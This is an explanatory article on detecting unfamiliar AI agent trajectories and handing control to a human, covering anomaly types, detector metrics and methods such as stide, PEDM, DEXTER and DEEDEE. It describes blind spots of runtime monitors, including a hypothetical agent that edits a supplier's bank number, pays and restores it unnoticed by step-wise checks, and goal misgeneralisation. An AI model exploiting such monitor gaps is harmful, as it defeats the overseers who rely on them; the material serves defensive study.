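# Detecting Novelty Across an AI Agent's Whole Trajectory, and Deciding When to Hand Over to a Human

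## What is a novel trajectory, and what should a detector of one do?

Novelty detection for AI agents means recognising, while an agent works, that its run has become unlike the runs people have learned to rely on. It draws on two lines of research. The first is the study of unusual observations, which *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a survey of the field, traces to nineteenth-century statistics. Computer-security researchers later took up the same problem to find intruders in streams of system activity. The second line, in machine learning, studies what happens to a trained system when its inputs stop resembling its training data. Agents need both because they act in long sequences, and a sequence can be strange even when no single item in it is.

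### The agent loop and the baseline

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly acts and receives a result until its task is over. A learned rule, called the policy, determines each action from what the agent has observed. In office software, the policy is usually a language model. Suppose a clerk asks such an agent to check this morning's invoice from a paper supplier and pay it if it is correct. A normal run might go as follows.

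1. The agent searches the mailbox and finds one message with a PDF attached.
2. It opens the PDF: 40 boxes of paper, £1,180.
3. It looks up the purchase order: 40 boxes, £1,180.
4. It looks up the delivery note: 40 boxes arrived on Tuesday.
5. It opens the supplier's record, which holds an address and a bank account number.
6. It checks the department's budget, which has enough left.
7. It drafts a payment in the accounting system.
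8. It files a copy of the invoice.
9. It submits the payment, and the bank confirms it.
10. It emails the clerk.

Each step pairs an action with an observation. Here the action is a tool call, meaning a request to another program such as the mailbox, and the observation is the tool result that comes back. The language model typically writes out some reasoning before it acts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, put the whole record into one expression:

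T = {I, (r₁, a₁, o₁), (r₂, a₂, o₂), …, (rₙ, aₙ, oₙ)}

I is the instruction, and rₜ, aₜ and oₜ are the reasoning, action and observation at step t. The trajectory is this ordered record of one run, and the prefix is the part recorded so far. After step 4 above, the prefix consists of the instruction and the first four triples. Robots go through the same loop, with camera images as observations and motor commands as actions, and much of the research on detectors comes from robotics.

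A trajectory is novel, or out-of-distribution, when it is improbable given a baseline, which is the set of normal runs it is compared with. The baseline might be last quarter's invoice runs after a clerk has checked them. Novelty depends on the baseline, so an invoice in Portuguese is novel for a firm with only British suppliers but routine for one that also buys in Lisbon.

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) covers agents trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward, and describes the task as identifying situations that the agent did not encounter in training. It separates sensory anomalies, which change what the agent observes but not how its surroundings work, from semantic anomalies, which change how the surroundings respond. For the invoice agent, a badly scanned PDF would be a sensory anomaly, and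 an accounting system that has started to reject drafts without a project code would be a semantic one. The framework assumes access to data from the training process. A firm that rents a language model has no such access, so its baseline will usually be a log of its own earlier runs.

Such a log goes out of date as normal behaviour changes, a problem that Chandola and colleagues list among the main difficulties of anomaly detection, along with the blurred boundary between normal and abnormal. They also distinguish novel patterns from other anomalies, because a novel pattern is typically added to the model of normal behaviour once detected, whereas other anomalies stay outside it. For example, the first Portuguese invoice may deserve an alarm, but by the fiftieth the detector should treat such invoices as normal.

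### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

The survey divides anomalies into three kinds, and all of them can turn up in the invoice run.

A point anomaly is a single item that is unusual compared with the rest of the data. If the agent deletes the supplier's record and no baseline run contains a deletion, that action alone is enough to flag the run as anomalous.

A contextual anomaly is an item that is unusual in its context but would be ordinary in another. For example, every baseline run contains a payment near the end, so a payment at step 2, before the agent has opened the purchase order, is unusual because it comes so early. To find it, a detector needs the position of a step as well as its content.

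A collective anomaly is a group of related items that is unusual together, although each item may be ordinary. Suppose the agent replaces the bank account number in the supplier's record, pays, and then restores the old number. Suppliers do change banks, so the baseline has many edits to account numbers, as well as hundreds of payments. But it has no run in which the agent edits the number, pays and then reverses the edit. *Anomaly Detection for Discrete Sequences* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) gives a simpler example from computer security, in which a user session repeatedly issues the login and password commands. Each command is normal, but the session may be an attempt to break in by guessing passwords.

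Which kind an anomaly belongs to depends on what the data include. If the log recorded at each step whether the account number had changed earlier in the run, the payment in the example would become a contextual anomaly, and a detector that examined one step at a time could find it. Chandola and colleagues describe this conversion in general terms. The conversion helps only if someone has guessed in advance which context will matter.

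Collective anomalies are the important kind for agents, and they are hard to detect. The 2009 survey found that most research on algorithms had dealt with simple anomalies, although the interesting anomalies in most applications were complex. It left out techniques for collective anomalies because they differ so much from the others. The companion survey on sequences notes that the length of the anomalous stretch is usually not known beforehand, so it could be anything from three steps to the entire run.

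### Novelty, failure and harm

When people say an agent is "going off the rails", they can mean at least three things: the run is novel, meaning unlike the baseline; the agent fails to do what the clerk asked; or the run harms the firm or someone else. Each can occur without the other two.

| Example from the invoice task | Novel? | Failed? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice is in Portuguese, the first of its kind. The agent reads it correctly and pays the right sum. | Yes | No | No |
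| The supplier has two open orders. The agent checks the invoice against the wrong one, finds a mismatch and returns the invoice, as it rightly does with mismatched invoices every week. A clerk pays it the next day, on time. | No | Yes | No |
| The agent pays correctly and, as in every baseline run, copies its confirmation to a mailing list on which outsiders can read the supplier's bank details. | No | No | Yes |

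As the last row shows, a detector will treat a harmful habit as normal if its baseline contains that habit, and better scoring cannot fix this.

Research on detectors supports the separation. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) observe in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that robots can often cope with unfamiliar observations, so a pure novelty detector raises alarms about situations the robot would have handled. Their own system therefore predicts failure only when a series of unfamiliar observations coincides with persistently high uncertainty in the policy's actions. Liu and colleagues, working with language-model agents, count a run as anomalous if it reaches the right result through pointless loops and detours, which waste money.

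One reason to look for novelty, rather than for the failure and harm that people care about, is that examples of failure are scarce. Römer and colleagues point out that provoking failures would endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that there are too many ways to fail to collect and label them all. Normal runs are easier to collect, so one-class detectors are fit on those alone. The alternative is to manufacture failures. Liu and colleagues took correct trajectories, planted an error at a chosen step and had a language model continue from there, which gave them 63,484 trajectories, half of them faulty. Training on these gives a detector examples of the three categories of error that the researchers planted, but how well it would detect a fourth is an open question.

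The other part of the answer concerns oversight. Developers can test a learned policy only in conditions that their data reach, and beyond those conditions a good record is weak evidence. The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) starts from the premise that robots in real settings will inevitably meet out-of-distribution situations, where they behave unreliably and unpredictably. Some policies fail visibly in new conditions, while others show goal misgeneralisation, which means they competently pursue a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines this as an agent earning little reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. Its example is a video-game agent trained on levels where the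 coin was always at the end. When the coin was moved, the agent ignored it and ran to the end anyway. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and adds the condition that the system must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, since otherwise it merely lacks the skill. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of sums with two unknowns, in which the model asks the user for each value before it answers. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked what 6 was. When two goals produce the same behaviour throughout training, tests under training conditions cannot distinguish them, so the difference can show only once conditions change.

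An unfamiliar situation is therefore a plausible moment to bring in a person, and several groups propose fallbacks for such situations. Nasvytis and colleagues mention a self-driving car that parks at the roadside and a computer system that escalates a security alert. In *EqC*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) built a robot controller that passes the task to a human expert after a set number of consecutive warnings, then trains on the expert's recovery. Their warning signal measures whether the robot's way of arriving at an action still fits what it learned from demonstrations, which is closer to competence than to novelty. A handover is the transfer of control over an unfinished task from agent to person.

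### Judging an unfinished run

A handover is useful only while part of the task remains to be done. In the run with the altered account number, the agent edits the number at step 6, which delays every later step by one, then sends the payment at step 10 and restores the old number at step 11. A detector that reads finished runs can use the full pattern of edit, payment and reversal, but only after the money has gone. A live monitor must decide by step 9, when the run contains only a changed account number and a draft payment. Honest runs also contain both whenever a supplier has changed banks. Liu and colleagues would halt the agent before its next step and return it to the state before the error, which works for a draft but not for a bank transfer.

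Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, a single-author preprint, states the requirement formally. If xₜ stands for everything the monitor records at step t, the anomaly score at that step must be a function of the steps so far and of nothing later:

sₜ = f(x₁, …, xₜ)

The detector raises an alarm at the first step t where sₜ exceeds a threshold θ. This rules out techniques that compare entire sequences. Chandola and colleagues explain in their survey of sequences that such techniques do not suit live use, but that techniques that score each short window or each new event can raise an alarm before the sequence ends.

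Prefixes also differ when nothing is wrong. Nearly all invoice runs look alike after two steps, but by nine they have had many chances to diverge. A detector should therefore compare a nine-step prefix with baseline prefixes of nine steps. Römer and colleagues found that scores in their robot data varied considerably during successful runs and were often lowest at the start, so they set a separate threshold for each point in the run.

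### Measures of a detector

The false-alarm rate is the share of normal runs on which the detector raises an alarm. Some papers count steps instead of runs, and the two rates can differ widely. A detector that raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal steps, independently each time, will interrupt about 10 per cent of normal ten-step runs and 87 per cent of normal 200-step runs. Dubey sets the threshold θ at the level of the run. He records the highest score in each healthy run of a validation set, then sets θ so that only a chosen share of those runs, say 5 per cent, exceed it. At a thousand normal invoices a week, that rate still means about fifty needless interruptions. If ten further runs are abnormal and the detector catches eight, about six in seven alarms are false. Chandola and colleagues report the same problem in intrusion detection, where there are millions of data items and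 a false-alarm rate of a few per cent can overwhelm an analyst.

Detection delay is the number of steps from onset to the alarm. Onset is the step at which the run departs from normal behaviour, which is step 6 in the altered-account run. An alarm at step 8 has a delay of two and comes in time, while one at step 11 has a delay of five and is too late to be useful except to investigators.

The third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), describes how well the scores rank cases. It is the probability that the detector scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose four normal runs score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two abnormal runs score 3.5 and 5. The abnormal run has the higher score in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it does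 not depend on a threshold, but it is not enough for choosing one. A detector whose score jumps only at the last step of every abnormal run can have a perfect AUROC and still be too late to prevent anything. Nasvytis and colleagues therefore also report the number of steps to detection, which they reduce with CUSUM, a running sum of deviations from normal.

All these figures depend on the detector's baseline as well as on the detector itself. When Dubey calibrated a monitor on runs of one small language model and applied it to another model with the same task and tools, it had an AUROC of 0.527 and raised false alarms on 75 per cent of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on healthy runs of the second model raised the AUROC to 0.885.

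## How can a whole run be unfamiliar when every step looks normal?

The probability of a run depends on how its steps fit together as well as on how common each step is. For a run x₁, …, xₙ, the rules of probability give

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of a step given everything before it. A detector that scores steps one at a time uses only P(x₁), P(x₂) and so on, and ignores the conditions behind the bars. In some novel runs those conditions hold all the evidence. In others each step holds a little evidence, but too little to justify an alarm. Agents are especially prone to such runs because their own actions largely determine what they observe next.

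### A rule that no pair of steps reveals

Suppose a normal run consists of three bits. The first two are fair coin flips, and the third is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A fault reverses the rule, so the third bit is always wrong.

| What the detector sees | Normal runs | Faulty runs |
|---|---|---|
| Any one bit | 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2 | The same |
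| Any two bits | 00, 01, 10 or 11, each with probability 1/4 | The same |
| All three bits | 000, 011, 101 or 110 | 001, 010, 100 or 111 |

A detector that sees only one or two of the bits receives identical data in both cases, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, regardless of its design or the number of runs it trains on. A detector that sees all three bits can reach 1. The same is true of longer rules. If the last of n bits always makes the number of ones even, any n − 1 of them look like coin flips, so a detector needs all n to find a violation.

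The same thing can happen with tool calls. Suppose the invoice agent can pay from a pound account or a euro account. Half the invoices are in euros, the agent pays half the invoices in each currency from the euro account, and it calls a currency converter whenever invoice and account differ. Then it reads an invoice for €1,180, selects the pound account and pays £1,180 without converting. The baseline has many euro invoices, payments from the pound account and payments without conversion, but no run that combines all three. It does have runs with each pair, since half the euro invoices need no conversion and half the payments from the pound account need none either.

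The pairs look completely normal only because the proportions are even. If one payment in ten came from the euro account, the agent would convert nine in ten euro invoices, and a detector that compared pairs could score an unconverted one as mildly suspicious. It would give the same score to the one in ten that the agent had correctly paid in euros. Real logs are rarely balanced, so pairs will often provide weak evidence like this, but it may not be enough to justify an alarm.

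A similar problem arose in computer security. Tan and Maxion (2002), in *Why 6?*, examined stide, a detector that slides a window along the calls a program makes to its operating system and counts the windows that never occur in normal data. Earlier experiments had shown that the window needed at least six calls to reveal every attack in a collection from the University of New Mexico, but not why. Tan and Maxion repeated the work and traced the number to one recording of an attack on the mail program sendmail. Every window of two to five calls in that recording also occurred in the normal data, which ran to about 1.8 million lines, but at six calls mismatches appeared. They attribute this to the attack's shortest "minimal foreign sequence" being six calls long. A minimal foreign sequence is one that is absent from the normal data although all its shorter pieces are present.

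The window length of six is therefore specific to that recording. Another group that Tan and Maxion cite found that windows of two worked just as well on its own data. Stide also ignores how often a sequence occurs. A detector that counted frequencies might have found the sendmail attack with a shorter window, but in the XOR example a shorter window would fail even with frequency counts.

### Small deviations that add up

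Adding up single-step scores doesn't help in the XOR example, because those scores are distributed identically in normal and faulty runs. It does help when every step is slightly off. For example, a supplier may have redesigned its paperwork, so the agent needs a little more reasoning than usual at each step to make sense of it.

To see how much it helps, let zₜ be the standardised score at step t, the raw score minus its baseline mean, divided by its baseline standard deviation. We assume these scores are independent and normally distributed in normal runs, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In shifted runs the mean is 0.5 at every step. Each run has 25 steps, and the detector may raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal runs.

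Take first a detector that raises an alarm when any single step exceeds a threshold c. A normal run passes only if all 25 steps stay below c. Writing Φ(c) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below c, the requirement is

Φ(c)²⁵ = 0.99, so Φ(c) = 0.9996 and c = 3.35.

In a shifted run, a step exceeds 3.35 with probability 1 − Φ(3.35 − 0.5) = 0.0022. The chance that at least one of 25 steps does so is 1 − 0.9978²⁵, or about 5 per cent.

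Now let the detector add up the 25 scores and apply a threshold to the total. In normal runs the total has mean 0 and standard deviation √25 = 5, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent puts the threshold at 2.33 × 5 = 11.6. In shifted runs the mean total is 25 × 0.5 = 12.5, and the chance of an alarm is

1 − Φ((11.6 − 12.5) / 5) ≈ 57 per cent.

Summing across steps helps because the shift in the total grows in proportion to the number of steps, n, while the random spread grows only with √n. A longer run therefore makes the shift much easier to detect in the total. It does almost nothing for a test that checks each step against a threshold, because the threshold has to rise as more steps create more chances for a false alarm.

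| Steps in the run | Shifted runs caught by single-step threshold | Caught by sum, independent steps | Caught by sum, correlated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5% | 57% | 20% |
| 50 | 6% | 89% | 40% |
| 100 | 6% | Over 99% | 72% |

The last column does not assume that steps' scores are independent, because in few agents they are. A confusing document tends to raise the scores of several steps in a row. The column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring steps, 0.25 between steps two apart, and so on. This raises the standard deviation of the total score in a normal 25-step run from 5 to 8.4. To keep false alarms at 1 per cent, the threshold must rise to 19.6, where the detector catches only 20 per cent of shifted runs. An engineer who overlooked the correlation and left the threshold at 11.6 would get false alarms on about 8 per cent of normal runs.

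Correlation reduces detection more when it doesn't fade with the distance between steps. An invoice that is awkward from beginning to end, for example, raises every score in the run together. If every pair of steps has a correlation of just 0.1, the sum catches 17 per cent of shifted 25-step runs and cannot catch more than 23 per cent however long the runs are. Setting the threshold from complete normal runs, as Dubey does, keeps the false-alarm rate at its intended level under either kind of correlation, but it cannot restore the lost sensitivity.

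The calculation also assumes that the shift is present from the first step. If it begins at step 16, the fifteen normal steps before it dilute it, and the plain sum catches only 9 per cent of such runs. CUSUM reduces this weakness by resetting its running sum to zero whenever the sum falls below zero.

### Errors that become inputs

An agent can cause a lasting shift of this kind by itself. Suppose two suppliers have similar names and the agent opens the wrong one's record at step 2. Every later lookup returns accurate information about the wrong firm. Each result is a normal response to the call before it, but the agent moves further from any situation in its baseline.

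The standard analysis of this process comes from imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's actions in recorded situations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that ordinary machine-learning theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same source, whereas a policy influences the situations on which it will be tested. They proved that errors can therefore grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations that the expert reaches. If J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π\*) the expert's, then

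J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε.

Over T steps, the chance that the policy leaves the expert's path is at most Tε. Once it has left, it may face situations it wasn't trained for, and in the worst case it incurs the maximum loss at each of up to T steps. Multiplying the chance of leaving by this worst-case total gives T²ε. If errors didn't affect later steps, the total would be only Tε.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, meaning that errors do grow this way in some tasks. They cite an example in which a system predicts each item of a sequence from the one before, and one slip makes every later output wrong until a second slip reverses it. With an error rate of 1 per cent on correct inputs, their formula gives 2.8 expected mistakes over 25 steps, compared with 0.25 if mistakes did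 not affect later steps. Over 100 steps it gives about 29, compared with 1.

The quadratic bound is a worst case. It uses an ε measured only in the situations the expert reaches, and it allows for mistakes that nobody can undo. Ross and colleagues show that growth becomes linear when both conditions change. If ε is instead the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, and if one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most uTε. For the invoice agent, u is small for a draft payment, which a clerk can delete, and large for a bank transfer. Ross and colleagues' training method, DAgger, targets the first condition by letting the policy act, asking the expert for the right action in each situation it reached, and adding the answers to the training data.

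More recent theory has narrowed the claim further. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied plain copying from recorded demonstrations, without DAgger's extra questions to the expert. They found that the policy's shortfall grows at most linearly with the length of the task if training uses the logarithmic loss (a standard penalty on the probability given to the expert's action), the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, one set of parameters serves all steps, and the policies under consideration include the expert's own. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to remove the effect of length, the shortfall did not grow with length. These findings are consistent with the T²ε inequality, because that inequality takes an error rate as given, while Foster and colleagues start from the number of demonstrations.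 They also show that quadratic growth can still be unavoidable when experts vary their choices. Clerks do vary theirs, so an agent trained on their work has no general guarantee of linear growth.

Language models have their own feedback loop, because everything they write becomes part of the text they continue from. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated this loop with a simple task. They gave a model a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50 per cent chance of having made no mistakes. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn would take 69 turns to fall below 50 per cent.

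To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy dropped further as the share of wrong totals rose, even in larger models. This matters for detection because a wrong total still looks like an ordinary number in the right format.

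Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect of earlier errors. That is good evidence against treating the loop as a fixed property of language models, but an agent whose mistakes change a database or a bank balance has a second loop that better reasoning may not remove. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) also disputes that errors accumulate steadily. It cites reports that error rates fall at certain points in a sequence. It also notes that taking the most common of several answers improves accuracy, which would be odd if every long answer deteriorated in the same way. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) lists the accumulation of small deviations as a structural risk for agents and describes how flawed intermediate results feed into later decisions. It adds that an agent may entrench an early bias when it tries to review its own work.

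### Noise that keeps its size but changes its pattern

Nasvytis and colleagues tested in 2024 whether detectors would notice a change in the relation between steps when the steps themselves stayed much the same. They were thinking of faults such as a smudge on a robot's camera, which produces a series of similar errors instead of scattered ones. Their noise follows the rule

Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where εₜ is a fresh random number at every step. In the normal part of an episode φ is 0, so each value is independent of the last. At a random moment φ changes, and from then on part of each value carries over into the next. In a harder version the carry-over comes from two steps back, so even neighbouring values stay uncorrelated and, as in the XOR example, a detector that compares adjacent pairs has nothing to find.

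The comparison depends on the noise staying the same size. With the researchers' example value of φ = 0.95, carry-over would more than triple the noise's standard deviation unless they scaled the noise down. They state that the magnitude stays constant but do not describe any scaling.

In the simplest task, the agent observes only the noise. The researchers tested PEDM, which they regarded as the state of the art. It scores each step by how far the new observation lies from a learned prediction. Their own detector, DEXTER, computes many statistics over the last ten observations and measures how easily the result can be separated from normal windows. They also tested two changepoint detectors, which use statistics to find when a data stream changes. To measure time to alarm, they added CUSUM to PEDM and DEXTER and aimed for false alarms in 1 per cent of normal episodes.

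| Detector | AUROC, carry-over from one step back | AUROC, from two steps back | Average steps to alarm (one back / two back) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.51 | 0.50 | 200 / 200 |
| Changepoint detector (Chan) | 0.64 | 0.64 | Not reported |
| Changepoint detector (OCD) | 0.79 | 0.77 | Not reported |
| DEXTER | 0.89 | 0.83 | 19.8 / 28.0 |

Episodes ended at 200 steps, and the researchers counted a missed anomaly as 200, so PEDM never raised an alarm. The reason is the same as in the XOR example. A model trained on independent noise can do no better than predict the average, and its errors have the same spread before and after the change, so CUSUM has no excess to accumulate. PEDM's chance-level score is also indirect evidence that the noise stayed the same size, because noise three times as large would have inflated the prediction errors. The AUROC figures slightly overstate the performance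 of all the detectors, since the researchers report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, which makes 0.5 the lowest possible result.

The researchers then added the noise to simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole) and moving a jointed arm to a target (Reacher). DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 17 of 18 tests with noise in the observations and in 11 of 12 with noise in the system's state. PEDM averaged 0.59 in the first set and 0.57 in the second. It did well in one group of tests, scoring between 0.81 and 0.87 when Reacher's observations carried over noise from the previous step.

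PEDM was clearly better at detecting severe, sudden changes. When the researchers added a large constant offset to the agent's actions in Cartpole, PEDM scored an AUROC of 1.0 and raised the alarm after 1.1 steps on average, while DEXTER scored 0.71 and took 53 steps. When they applied a strong external force, PEDM raised the alarm just as quickly, and DEXTER didn't raise one within the episode. PEDM can respond to a single large prediction error, whereas DEXTER's ten-step window needs time to fill with abnormal data. On severe changes in Reacher, however, PEDM usually ranked the steps well but was slow to raise the alarm. Under the strong force, it had an AUROC of 0.98 but typically reached the end of the episode without an alarm, while DEXTER, with an AUROC of 0.69, raised one after 55 steps. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using both detectors together.

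DEXTER and PEDM both failed in the part of Reacher where noise disturbed the arm's actual state and each step's noise depended partly on the previous step's. DEXTER scored between 0.51 and 0.56 and PEDM between 0.51 and 0.55, and both took more than 189 steps on average to detect the noise at every noise level. DEXTER scores each dimension of the observation separately and averages the results, so it cannot use relations between dimensions, and a change in only a few dimensions may disappear in the average.

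### How much machinery is needed

DEXTER computes 794 statistics for each dimension of each window. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, kept its general design but replaced the 794 with two. One is the mean of the last ten values. The other measures how close the latest value is to the earlier ones in the window:

k = s · exp(−d / σ²)

where d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and each of the others, and s and σ are settings that control the scale. Training on 45 episodes took about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER and four for PEDM.

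DEEDEE lost little accuracy. With noise in the observations of Cartpole and Reacher, it beat DEXTER in six of twelve tests and tied in one. With noise in the state, it won ten of twelve. It also scored 0.70, 0.87 and 0.77 on the Reacher tests where both older detectors had failed, which shows that the evidence was detectable. Aljaafari and colleagues' own results show PEDM ahead of DEEDEE, by 0.87 to 0.82, in one of the twelve tests with noisy observations, although they claim that DEEDEE won all twelve.

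Neither statistic measures correlation over time directly, and the researchers leave open why the two statistics detect it. Averaging explains part of it. The mean of ten independent values, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of 0.32 because highs and lows cancel. If each value has a correlation of 0.95 with the next, they cancel much less, and the mean has a standard deviation of 0.92. The window's mean therefore varies about three times as much as it would with independent values, even though single values are no larger. Correlated values also lie closer together, which raises k. When the researchers removed either statistic, performance usually fell, and the similarity measure alone did little better than chance on the Reacher tests with changed forces, masses and actions.

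The comparison suggests that most of DEXTER's advantage over PEDM on correlated noise came from using a window, and little from the number of statistics. Two statistics were not enough for the five severe changes in Reacher, where DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72, while PEDM scored 0.95 or more on four of them.

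## How can a sequence of steps be scored for unfamiliarity?

An anomaly score compares new steps with a model fitted beforehand to normal runs. The model can be as simple as a list of which tools have followed which, or as complex as a neural network that predicts the next observation. The choice matters because every kind of score cannot detect some anomalies, however much normal data is available.

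### Unseen subsequences

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) tried to detect break-ins from a program's system calls, its requests to the operating system. The complete sequence of calls in almost any run of a large program is likely to be new, but they found that the order of neighbouring calls is very consistent. Their database therefore records only which calls have followed each call one place later, two places later and so on, up to k places.

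The same method works with tool names. Suppose the invoice agent's baseline consists of two runs, one ordinary and one in which the supplier had changed banks:

- read, order, draft, submit, email
- read, edit, order, draft, submit, email

With k = 2, they produce this database:

| Tool | Seen one place later | Seen two places later |
|---|---|---|
| read | order, edit | draft, order |
| edit | order | draft |
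| order | draft | submit |
| draft | submit | email |
| submit | email | nothing |

Now the agent edits the account number, pays and restores the old number. Its calls are read, edit, order, draft, submit, edit, email. A run of L calls contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs to check, which is 11 for L = 7 and k = 2. Four are missing from the database: "edit" one place after "submit", "email" one place after "edit", "edit" two places after "draft", and "email" two places after "submit". The score is 4/11, or 36 per cent. The first mismatch appears only at the second edit, after the agent has paid.

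Forrest and colleagues built a database for the mail program sendmail from 112 artificial messages that covered as many of its normal functions as possible. The messages produced more than 1.5 million calls but only about 1,500 database entries when using windows of six calls. Successful attacks on sendmail had mismatch rates between 0.3 and 4.2 per cent. A forwarding loop, which is a nuisance but not an attack, scored 1.8 per cent, so the score did not rank events by harm. The researchers set no alarm threshold and added every mismatch from their normal messages to the database, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate for real mail.

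The method ignores the parameters of each call, so it can't distinguish an agent's payment to the supplier from a payment to a fraudster. It also checks only pairs of calls, so it would miss a violated XOR rule at any window length. Stide, the later detector that Tan and Maxion examined, stores whole windows and can represent such a rule if the window is long enough. But long windows need much more normal data, because 20 tools allow 64 million possible windows of six calls, and a small log will lack many of the harmless windows.

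### Sequence likelihood

Tan and Maxion compared stide, which ignores frequency, with a detector that estimates the probability of each event from the events before it. They planted unseen sequences of two to nine items in artificial data. Stide found a planted sequence only when its window was at least as long as the sequence. The probabilistic detector had no such limit, but the test favoured it because they built the sequences from rare fragments, which a detector that uses frequencies can pick up.

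A likelihood score extends this idea to the entire prefix. Engineers fit a model that gives the probability of the next step, and the monitor computes the surprise of each step as it arrives:

sₜ = −log₂ P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A step with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and a step with probability 1/1,000 has about 10. By the chain rule, the surprises of all steps add up to −log₂ of the probability of the whole run. With a good enough model, this score can detect the XOR fault, because the third bit is impossible given the first two.

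Total surprise needs a correction for length, since it rises with every step. If each step has a surprise of 1 bit, a ten-step run has a probability of about one in a thousand and a twenty-step run about one in a million, though neither is unusual. Averaging the surprise over the steps removes this trend, but it also dilutes a single surprising step. One 10-bit step among nineteen 1-bit steps raises the average only to 1.45 bits. Averages also vary more in short runs than in long ones, so the threshold still has to depend on length.

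The score also depends on what counts as a step. If the score is an average over tokens, the word fragments that language models process, a 5,000-token contract will far outweigh a 20-token payment instruction. One remedy is to average within each step first, then across steps.

Repetition causes the opposite error by making a broken run look normal. Suppose an agent normally searches with probability 0.6 and reads with probability 0.4, and each choice is independent. A search has a surprise of 0.74 bits and a read has 1.32, so normal runs average 0.97 bits per step. An agent stuck in a loop that searches twenty times in a row averages 0.74, the lowest value possible. A detector that scores runs only by high surprise will rank this run as the most normal, even though a healthy agent would produce it in only about one of every 27,000 twenty-step runs.

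Language models tend to make the problem worse because they give increasing probability to text that repeats their context. Subtracting the surprise expected under the model's own predictions at each step works for the searching agent above, but it doesn't flag a language model that has adapted to a loop, because the actual and expected surprise are both close to zero. It is safer to compare the average surprise with that of baseline prefixes of the same length, raise an alarm when it is unusually low or unusually high, and count repeated steps separately.

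An agent's own language model usually assigns high probability to the agent's actions because it has just produced them, so how improbable it rates the tool results may be more informative. A separate model fitted to normal runs can score the actions. Either way, the monitor needs token probabilities, which firms that rent a model may not receive.

*Diffusing Trajectory Optimization Problems for Recovery During Multi-Finger Manipulation* (Kumar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies a likelihood score to a robot's possible future steps instead of its past ones. A robot hand turns a screwdriver using a diffusion model, a network that learns to restore data corrupted by random noise. From the current state, the model generates several possible continuations of the task. The score measures how well the model can restore these continuations after noise is added, and a low average score triggers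 a recovery movement. Recovery improved performance on the physical task by 96 per cent, a figure that reflects the recovery movements as well as the detector. Because the score uses only the current state of the hand and the object, it cannot distinguish two histories that end in the same state.

### Prediction error

When observations are numbers, such as joint angles, a monitor can predict the next observation and use the prediction error as its unfamiliarity score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) describes one such monitor, PEDM. Nasvytis and colleagues found that PEDM could not detect correlated noise.

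1. Run the trained policy in its normal environment and record each state, action and next state.
2. Train five neural networks on different random resamples of these records. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a mean and a variance for every feature of the next state.
3. At each live step, draw 200 possible next states from each network, which makes 1,000 predictions.
4. Compute the squared error of each prediction against the state that actually follows, and combine the errors into one score. The threshold comes from normal transitions held back from training.

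The variances allow for randomness in the environment, while differences between the networks reflect a lack of training data. The way the errors are combined affects the detector's sensitivity. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a comparison of eight detectors, take the smallest of all the errors:

zₜ = min ‖sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁‖²

Here s is the true state and ŝ is a predicted one. The score is high only if every prediction is far from the true state, so PEDM tolerates ordinary noise and is good at detecting when an action no longer has its usual effect.

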